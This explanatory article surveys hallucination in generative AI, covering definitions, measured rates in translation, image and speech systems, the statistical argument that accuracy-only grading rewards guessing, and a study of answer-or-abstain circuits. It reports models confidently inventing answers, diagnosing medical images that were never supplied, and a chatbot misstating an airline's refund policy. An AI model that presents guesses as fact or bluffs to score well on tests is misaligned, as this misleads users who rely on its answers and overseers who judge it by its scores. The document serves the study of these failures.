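# Hallucination in Generative AI and How It Is Measured in Speech and Text

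## What counts as a hallucination, and what is the output checked against?

In generative AI, a hallucination is fluent output, presented as true or faithful, that the relevant evidence does not support. Chatbots and programs that summarise, translate, transcribe speech or describe pictures all produce hallucinations. An invented passage usually reads as smoothly as the correct text around it, so readers have to check the evidence to catch it. The relevant evidence differs from tool to tool, and published "hallucination rates" vary with it.

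In a well-known case, Air Canada's support chatbot told a customer that the airline would grant a bereavement discount retroactively if the customer applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy did not allow retroactive claims, and in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages.

In a hypothetical example from speech, a doctor dictates "the patient will come back in March" and then leaves the recorder running in an empty room. The transcript contains that sentence followed by "She has stopped taking her tablets", which nobody said. Researchers found whole invented sentences when they tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper in 2023.

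### How the two kinds of system write

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Engineers call the pieces tokens; a token is a word or a fragment of one. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, either the likeliest or one drawn by weighted chance, and adds it to the text. Then the model computes the probabilities again for the longer text, and so on until the answer ends. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write the procedure as a product:

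$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the answer, which has *T* tokens, and each factor is the probability of one token given the input and all the tokens before it. No step checks whether the finished sentence is true. The answer is true when training has made the true continuation the likely one. Otherwise, the same procedure produces a false sentence that is just as well formed.

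A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text, a task called automatic speech recognition (ASR) or speech-to-text. The software first cuts the recording into segments, short stretches of audio that are often one utterance long. In a common design, used by Whisper, it then converts each segment into a chart of how loud each pitch is at each moment. The encoder, the first half of the model, turns the chart into lists of numbers that represent the sound. The decoder, the second half, writes the transcript token by token, using both the encoder's numbers and the words it has already written. The decoder does much the same job as an LLM, with sound as an extra input.

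Researchers score a speech recogniser by comparing its output, segment by segment, with a reference transcript of what the speaker said, made by human listeners. When a chatbot answers a question from what it learned in training, there is no equivalent of the recording, so evaluators have to choose what to check the answer against.

### Three standards

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street in London and is asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarising might well mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might mark it correct.

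Researchers who study summarisation check output against the source, which is the document, recording or image the user supplied. This is the older standard, and it comes from work on translation and summarisation. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if it contains any run of words the input document does not support, however good the summary is otherwise.

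Real-world facts became the usual standard for checking output once people began asking LLMs questions without attaching a document. Most users have this standard in mind. Using it requires an authoritative outside source, and such sources conflict and go out of date.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to that standard in *HalluLens*, a set of tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They say a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its training data or the prompt. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might be asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and name Tokyo in 2021. The answer is wrong, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it matches the training data, so Bang and colleagues call it a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination.

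This standard is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues use two stand-ins. They draw questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and they ask about things that do not exist, such as an imaginary Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, so that no training text can support any details the model gives. A harder problem to get around is that a model passes when it repeats a falsehood from its training data, because the data supports it. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to know whether the model garbled what it had learned, but it is little help to a person who believed the answer.

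Liu and colleagues do not pick a winner. They ask every test to declare a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world the model could see) and a conflict policy (which source prevails when two disagree). An evaluator then splits the output into separate claims and assigns each one a value of true, false or unknown. In their notation, output *y* hallucinates if and only if

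$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

where *C(y)* is the set of claims in the output, and *T* assigns the value given the input *x*, the reference world *W* and the policy *P*. With the Holmes passage, a policy of "the passage prevails" makes the reply a hallucination, and a policy of "the real world prevails" clears it.

Under the formula, a claim with the value "unknown" does not count as a hallucination. In one of their examples, a model invents a capital for Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, and adds that two million people live there. The capital counts as hallucinated, but the population figure does not, although nothing supports it. It would count under the summarising rule of 2020. The formula also classes a whole answer as hallucinated if even one claim is false, so longer answers are more likely to fail. If every claim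 has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with one claim fails 2% of the time and an answer with 30 claims fails about 45% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also try to exclude some wrong answers based on their cause. They argue that an agent that reads a web page correctly and then chooses a poor action has made a planning error, and that a model that bluffs because training rewarded confident answers has an incentive problem. The first exclusion works, but the second is hard to reconcile with their own formula. The formula depends only on the claims in the output, so a confident bluff that turns out to be false counts as a hallucination whatever caused it.

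### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Researchers often divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, but the meanings of these terms vary between papers. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) illustrates the older usage with a document that mentions an earthquake in 2020. A summary that dates the earthquake to 2015 contains an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. A summary that adds a sentence about a flood contains an extrinsic one because the document doesn't mention a flood and so neither supports nor refutes it.

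In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues call output intrinsic when it is inconsistent with the input. They include output that the input merely fails to support, so the flood sentence counts as intrinsic. They reserve "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the training data, and Agnimo and colleagues follow them. This boundary is not perfectly sharp either. Bang and colleagues add that the input can neither support nor refute an extrinsic hallucination. That is also true of the flood, so if the flood appears nowhere in the training data, it seems to fit both definitions.

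*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another usage, which classifies hallucinations by cause. Under this usage, intrinsic hallucinations come from flawed reasoning, and extrinsic ones come from errors or gaps in the model's knowledge. Nobody can classify the flood sentence this way just by reading it. Someone who reads that a new method halves "extrinsic hallucinations" therefore needs the paper's definition to interpret the result.

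### Faithful or factual

Output is faithful if it agrees with the source and factual if it agrees with the world, and it can be one without the other. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers "Paris", the answer is factual but unfaithful. The Tokyo answer above was faithful to what the model had learned but not factual, because later events had made it out of date.

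How much it matters that a true statement is unsupported by the source depends on the task. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) acknowledges that correct facts from outside the document could improve a summary. Tests that check output against a supplied source usually count such facts as hallucinations anyway. Agnimo and colleagues use RAGTruth, a collection of LLM responses based on supplied passages or data, in which human annotators marked the unsupported parts. In their scoring, one marked part makes the whole response hallucinated, even if the marked statement is true.

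A transcript should add nothing to what the speaker said, even if the addition would be helpful. If a witness gives the wrong date, a correct transcript contains the wrong date, and a recogniser that wrote the right one would have made an error. Researchers still disagree about which transcript errors count as hallucinations, but they check the transcript against the recording, regardless of whether what the speaker said is true.

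The distinction also matters for remedies. Bang and colleagues point out that abstention, meaning a refusal to answer or a response such as "I don't know", prevents invented content without adding to the model's knowledge. Giving the model retrieved documents can make its answers more factual, though someone may still need to check them.

### Tool by tool

The table sets out the usual evidence for seven common tools, with an output that would count against each.

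| Tool | What its output has to match | Example of a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | The facts of the world, the supplied documents or the training data, depending on the test | Naming Haruki Murakami as winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse |
| Summarising | The document | A flood in the summary of a report that mentions only an earthquake |
| Translation | The source text, and in some tests the instruction as well | A shop name that the original lacks |
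| Transcription | The recording, usually by way of a reference transcript | A sentence written over silence |
| Image description | The image | A diagnosis from a scan that never arrived |
| Image generation | The prompt | A significant object that nobody asked for |
| Speech synthesis | The text to be read aloud | Extra words in the spoken version |

Image generation fits the scheme least well. A prompt for a dog on a beach leaves the breed, the weather and the sea to the model, so every picture must contain things the prompt does not mention. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) proposes measuring what a model adds beyond the prompt separately from whether the picture contains what the user asked for, though someone still has to decide which additions are faults.

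The tools also differ on how they classify repetition. Wu and colleagues count a translation that gets stuck repeating one character as hallucinated. *HALAS* (2026), a human-labelled collection of speech recognisers' errors, gives such looping its own label.

### A measured result for translation

Wu and colleagues built their translation test by searching for failures. They sampled 370,000 English texts for each of 11 target languages and had four commercial LLMs translate every text. Three LLM judges, language models that grade another model's output, examined the 16 million translations. Professional linguists then checked each translation that at least two judges had flagged as a hallucination. This left 5,435 confirmed hallucinations, or about one for every 3,000 translations.

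They then gave the source texts of those 5,435 cases to 17 LLMs from 2024 and 2025. The hallucination rate, the share of translations that the judges placed in any of four categories, ranged from 33.19% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 83.99% for ByteDance's Seed-X-PPO-7B. All of these texts had already caused at least one LLM to hallucinate. In the original collection, the rate was highest for texts of fewer than 50 characters, at about 0.24%, less than a hundredth of the lowest rate on the selected texts.

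Their definition is also wide. It covers invented content, such as a Chinese translation of "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" in which the speaker buys the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site, but it also covers untranslated text and text in the wrong language. A list of dates translated into Chinese when the user wanted Japanese is useless as a translation, but it contains nothing invented. Wrong-language output made up 69.2% of the cases from GPT-4o-mini in the collection.

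All 11 target languages have plenty of training text, so the low everyday rate does not necessarily apply to others. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) includes a preliminary look at translation into English from languages with far less. Hallucinations were common for Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad, though the analysis gives no rate. In many cases, the models invented their entire output for medical conversations. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) may provide better coverage, as it had professional translators mark up 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs.

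### A measured result for images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models describe images they were never given. Its benchmark, Phantom-0, contains questions that refer to an attached picture, in 20 categories of medicine, science and everyday life, but no picture is attached. A model fails if it describes visual details without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the image is missing. The leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, failed more than 60% of the time on average. With added instructions of the kind evaluators commonly put in prompts, most models failed 90% to 100% of the time.

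The team asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose non-existent medical images of five kinds, 200 times for each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but the model diagnosed diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and skin cancer. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive a frightening diagnosis with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

Asadi and colleagues' 60% figure is a share of questions about absent pictures, so it doesn't measure how often a model misdescribes a picture it has received. They call the behaviour a "mirage" rather than a hallucination. By their definitions, a hallucinating model adds ungrounded details to a real task, such as a false citation in an essay, while a model in a mirage makes up the input itself and builds the conversation on it. The distinction is useful for diagnosis, but a confident account of a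 missing scan is still fluent output that no evidence supports, so it would be odd to exclude it from a definition of hallucination.

Later work suggests that training can remove much of the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested blank and mismatched images in 15 configurations built on 10 base models. Mirage rates ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before a two-stage retraining and from 2.9% to 18.1% after it. The retrained models no longer described blank images, and their remaining failures involved mismatched images from the same field as the correct one. Retraining also made the models decline to answer about some valid images.

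### When the rate comes from a stopwatch

*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) studies speech synthesis systems that read text aloud in a copied voice. It defines hallucinated content as repeated, skipped or invented words, but detects it from the duration of the clip alone. A clip is flagged if it lasts more than one second per word of the target text, or more than one and a half times as long as a real recording of the same words. This rule flagged 2.5% or 4.1% of clips from Qwen3-TTS, depending on how the user supplies the voice, and 18.5% from an older system, XTTS-v2.

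Two of the researchers then listened to 100 flagged and 100 unflagged clips. They found hallucinated content in 54 of the flagged clips (calculated from their reported recall) and 3 of the unflagged ones. Baroudi and colleagues conclude that the flagged rates overestimate the true ones. That looks right for XTTS-v2, where adding 54% of the flagged share to 3% of the rest gives about 12%. For Qwen3-TTS, the same calculation gives roughly 4.3% and 5.1%, which are higher than the flagged rates because so many clips were unflagged that the estimated misses outnumber the false alarms. These estimates are rough, since they rely on only three hallucinations found in unflagged clips and assume that the audit's proportions hold for every system, but they do mean that the low flagged rates could be too low.

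### The dispute over the word

In computing, "hallucination" first had a positive meaning. Computer vision researchers used it for adding plausible detail to a blurred image, often a face, to sharpen it. Translation researchers then used it for output unrelated to the source, and the public learned the word through chatbots. The Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense to its definition in 2023.

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there. Confabulation is filling a gap in memory with a false account, without intending to deceive. The title of Smith, Greaves and Panch's 2023 article, *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, poses the choice between the two terms. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the journal NEJM AI, argues for "confabulation" on the grounds that "hallucination" wrongly places an LLM's error in perception.

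Speech recognisers complicate that answer. A 2026 Perspective in the journal NPP-Digital Psychiatry and Neuroscience argues that the phantom words in their transcripts are closer to true hallucination. The comparison is partly apt, because a recogniser takes in an external signal, and words written over silence resemble a voice heard in an empty room. A chatbot answering from its training has no perception to go wrong. But the decoder that writes the phantom words predicts text much as an LLM does, and filling a silence with likely text looks much like confabulation. Image models that describe a missing scan are no easier to classify.

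Other critics reject any psychiatric term. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has objected that calling plain errors "hallucinations" treats software as a person and makes the errors sound like quirks. Her objection is fair, and it applies equally to "confabulation".

The reasons for keeping the word "hallucination" are mostly practical. Liu and colleagues consider it too entrenched to ban or replace, and would rather make people state what they mean by it. A shared word also lets a single search find research on translation, transcripts and pictures, which matters when several of these tools use the same decoder design. A new name would not resolve the main ambiguity, because readers of a 5% "confabulation rate" would still need to know what the testers counted, what they checked it against and what they divided by.

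## Why do text generators give false answers instead of saying they do not know?

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI and one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example and offers a two-part explanation for such errors.

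Developers train text generators in two stages. In pretraining, they fit a model to a very large body of text to produce a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model so that it answers questions helpfully and accurately. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to false statements even if the text is flawless, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward models for guessing. *Nature* published a revised version of their argument in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

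### The Is-It-Valid problem

The first part of the argument is that writing only true statements should be at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. A model that wrote only true statements would in effect have sorted everything it might have written into true and false.

Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. The training text contains only valid ones. They then define a yes-or-no test, the Is-It-Valid problem, in which a judge labels each item as valid or as an error. Half the items come from the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random.

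Any language model can serve as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and to label it an error otherwise. The model's mistakes as a writer and as a judge are then related by

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

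- err is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model mislabels as a judge.
- |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid texts and of errors. When the texts are answers to questions, the fraction becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question over the smallest number of wrong ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the texts above the 1/|*E*| threshold. δ is the gap between the probability that the model writes one of them and the probability that the training distribution produces one.

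The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. When the judge labels an error as valid, that error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. The judge labels valid texts as errors when the model gives each of them too little probability. If δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Valid texts below the threshold can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's probability, so the rest of what it puts there must fall on errors.

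To apply the formula to a single birthday, suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and leave out leap days and "I don't know" for now. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The model has no information about the birthday, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge labels every date an error. Its only mistake is on the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is almost the same.

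### Facts that appear once

A real training set contains many birthdays, so the error rate over all birthday questions depends on how many are missing. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already shown how to estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear in the log only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is roughly 20%.

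In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday facts would concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. A base model should therefore err on at least about 20% of these further facts. The expected errors are on the birthdays missing from the text. The model may have memorised the facts that appeared once, which are used only to estimate the share that is missing.

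The 20% is also a share of statements rather than of people. Suppose 80 of 100 training statements give the birthdays of eight celebrities, ten times each, and the other 20 give the birthdays of 20 private individuals. The statements that appear once make up 20% of the total but cover 71% of the people. The predicted error rate assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often that person appears in the training text. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate.

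The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), turns on a simple observation. If birthdays follow no pattern, training produces the same model whatever an unseen person's birthday happens to be. One can therefore imagine choosing the date after training has finished, and no judge can do better than a coin toss on it. The full result holds with at least 99% probability:

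$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Here sr is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, *N* is the number of training examples, and |*E_c*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 is the number of valid responses each question now has, the true date and "I don't know". With sr at 20% and δ at 0, the lower bound is about 19% for a billion examples but less than 8% for a million, so 20% is an approximation for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is roughly sr, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

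The theory predicts few errors on facts that the training text repeats, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. But models have notoriously invented references to books and articles, even though publications usually appear in several places, such as CVs and library indexes. Because of this repetition, Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason why a model must invent references. They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause of the invented ones, since a model has to store a great deal besides titles.

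Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives text as tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

### What the bound assumes

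The argument is stronger because it assumes error-free training text. Real text contains falsehoods that a model can repeat, so the true error rate should be higher than the bound.

Calibration matters more. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance. Keeping the δ in the bound small is a weaker requirement, because δ compares the model with the training text at only one threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the training text, and if δ were large, simply rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would reduce that penalty. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

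The formula allows a model to make no errors by always replying "I don't know". The model gives that reply a probability of 1, but the training text contains it only occasionally, so δ is close to 1 and cancels the first term of the bound. The formula also allows a model that only copies training examples to make no errors, because δ is large when a model gives no probability to the valid statements it hasn't seen. Neither model matches the full range of the training text, which is the goal of pretraining.

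The argument therefore applies to base models, which few people use directly. After post-training, δ can be large and the bound may be very weak. The argument also does not explain hallucinations such as an invented flood in a summary. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because a checker could compare the output with the document and discard the mistakes.

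According to Kalai and colleagues, a study of real training runs by Miao and Kearns largely supports the predicted relationship between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear only once in the training data.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Giving up calibration does not necessarily prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study this in the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, where every training statement is true. They define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. In this framework, a model with no innovation cannot hallucinate, but a model with some innovation hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not fix this as long as the innovation remains.

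Their result assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That's reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can correctly state a sum that no training text contains. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up answers in a fixed database, uses a calculator for sums and says "I don't know" to everything else. The calculator's answers can be both new and correct. So innovation leads to hallucination where there is no pattern to learn, but not necessarily elsewhere.

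Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that hallucination is inevitable for any model. In one proof, they list all possible models and questions, then define the true answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model is wrong on the second, and so on. Another proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong for infinitely many programs.

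OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, argues instead that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a hallucination. The halting proof allows only two outputs, neither of which is an abstention, and the first proof counts any output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". Mohsin and colleagues regard a refusal as a failure too, since it leaves the model incomplete. But an honest "I don't know" presents nothing false as true, so it isn't a hallucination in the usual sense. The proofs do establish that no model can answer every question correctly, and OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%.

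### Why later training leaves the problem in place

Post-training reduces hallucination but has not eliminated it. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three post-trained chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek said "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it did not know or asked for context.

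The second part of the argument is that developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for abstaining, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing hallucinations.

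Their remedy is to pick a confidence threshold *t*, deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error and tell the model so in the question. The expected score of a guess becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, a slip that the Nature version corrects.) A guess with a 75% chance of being right then earns 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as abstaining. The table gives the expected score of a guess at several levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores 0.

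| Chance that the guess is right | No deduction | *t* = 0.5 (deduct 1) | *t* = 0.75 (deduct 3) | *t* = 0.9 (deduct 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT once used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty and that developers should build it into the main benchmarks rather than rely on separate hallucination tests.

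The ranking of two OpenAI models depends on how their answers are graded. In the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without mentioning any penalty. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with one point off for each error, it scores −56 per hundred questions against −5 for GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was also more accurate, by 21.8% to 20.2%.

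The error rate depends on whether it includes questions the model did not attempt. GPT-5-mini was wrong on 20.8% of all the questions but on about 57% of those it attempted.

One simple fix is to have a model answer a question twice and abstain if it judges that its two answers disagree. In tests on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, this reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the fix. When the question stated how it would be graded, the fix raised every model's score at every penalty tested.

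The result with no penalty is less impressive than it looks because the researchers changed the procedure for that case, having the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The results with penalties are more informative. Without the fix, all four models scored below zero at deductions of 3 and 9 points, worse than a program that always abstained, even though the question stated the penalty.

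These experiments show that ordinary grading favours guessing, but they do not measure how much of today's hallucination it has caused. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy than o4-mini, so developers do not always follow this incentive. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that abstains well when told the penalty for a wrong answer may still guess when the prompt does not mention one.

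Search tools help by supplying facts that the model never learned or has stored badly. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a database built entirely from the training text could help with references. But when a search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better than "I don't know" under right-or-wrong grading. Search also may not prevent errors such as miscounting letters.

### Inside small models

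Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the point inside a model where its processing determines whether it will answer or abstain. They studied ten open, post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The questions came from three collections that mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about a passage that doesn't contain the information needed to answer them.

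Nguyen and colleagues calculated a margin from the scores a model gives to its possible first tokens. They took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

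The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they could not answer. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

To find the parts responsible, the team put an adjustable gate on each component of the network and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question. They then applied pressure to open every gate, and separately to close every gate, and found that a median of 5.2% of components resisted. Among these, the components that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push to answer builds up first and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

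Their interventions support part of this account. Moderately amplifying the abstaining components reduced unsupported answers by about ten percentage points but raised needless abstentions by about as much. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers. Removing the answering components flipped far more decisions from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the other way (3.4%), the opposite of what one would expect if the two sets of components simply competed. The answering components seem to help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, as well as pushing it to answer.

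The models also abstained on 32% of the questions they could have answered, so they were not simply biased towards guessing. A small classifier trained on signals from the identified components cut that figure to 12.7% and raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 points to 81.4%. This suggests that the models contained more information about whether a question was answerable than their behaviour reflected.

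Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the date of Kalai's birthday, which the model had not learned. They also experimented on finished models, so their results can't establish whether right-or-wrong grading produced the pattern.

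## Why do speech recognisers write words that nobody said?

A speech recogniser works from a recording, whereas a chatbot often has only what it learned in training. But the recording alone rarely determines every word, because many phrases sound nearly alike, speakers mumble and microphones pick up noise. The recogniser therefore also relies on what it has learned about which words usually follow which. When it relies on those patterns more than on the sound, the transcript can contain fluent text that nobody spoke.

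### Sound against expectation

Until a few years ago, recognisers had a separate part for each influence. An acoustic model scored how well a candidate sentence *Y* accounted for the sound *X*, and a language model scored how likely the sentence was as text. The recogniser chose the sentence with the highest product:

$$\hat{Y} = \arg\max_{Y} \; P(X \mid Y)\, P(Y)$$

People often mishear Jimi Hendrix's lyric "kiss the sky" as "kiss this guy". Suppose a recogniser's language model rates the lyric as 50 times more likely than the misheard version, but somebody clearly says "kiss this guy", and the sound favours those words by 1,000 to 1. The combined odds then favour the correct phrase, "kiss this guy", by 20 to 1. If noise reduces the sound's odds to 5 to 1, the combined odds favour the lyric by 10 to 1. In silence the sound favours neither phrase, so the language model alone determines the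 outcome.

Whisper has no such separate parts, because its decoder learned to use the sound and the preceding words together from the same training examples. The sound and the expected text can still favour different words, but nobody can directly read off how much each contributed to the output.

If a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, so the decoder should write its end marker at once. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) argues that Whisper is worst at stopping, because OpenAI trained it to write fluent text. As a safeguard, Whisper estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech. According to *Why Whisper invents words during silence, and how to stop it* (Popular AI, 2026), the software by default discards a segment only if this score is above 0.6 and the average log probability of the written tokens is below −1 (about 37% per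 token). A confident "thank you" is therefore kept however high the no-speech score is. The score also isn't an independent check, because it comes from the same decoder that writes the text (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*).

### Four designs

Recognisers differ in how far their output can stray from the audio. An encoder-only recogniser, such as Meta's wav2vec 2.0, divides the recording into short frames and labels each one with a letter or a "blank". Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) then merges adjacent repeats and removes the blanks. In an example from *Joint Beam Search Integrating CTC, Attention, and Transducer Decoders* (2024), the labels a, a, blank, a, blank, b, b become "aab". No label depends on the labels before it. Silence should produce only blanks, and the text cannot have more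 letters than the recording has frames.

A transducer also uses blanks and moves forward through the frames, but it takes the text written so far into account. An encoder-decoder such as Whisper instead uses attention, which lets the decoder draw on any part of the segment at each step. *Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition* (2015) explains that attention, unlike CTC and transducers, need not move forward through the audio. This freedom makes long recordings harder to transcribe. *A comparison of end-to-end models for long-form speech recognition* (2019) found that standard attention models performed poorly on whole YouTube videos. Forcing the attention to move forward, together with one other change, made them perform as well as a transducer.

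The newest design uses an LLM as the decoder. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes its three parts: a speech encoder, a connector that converts the encoder's output into a form the LLM can process, and the LLM itself. The LLM's training on text gives it biases, including one towards words that often occur together.

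| Design | Link to the audio | Influence of earlier words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-only (CTC) | One label or blank per frame, in order | None directly | wav2vec 2.0 |
| Transducer | Moves through the frames in order, with blanks | Yes | Parakeet-TDT |
| Encoder-decoder | Attention to any part of the segment | Yes | Whisper |
| LLM-based | Converted audio is part of the LLM's input | Yes, with expectations from general text | Qwen3-ASR |

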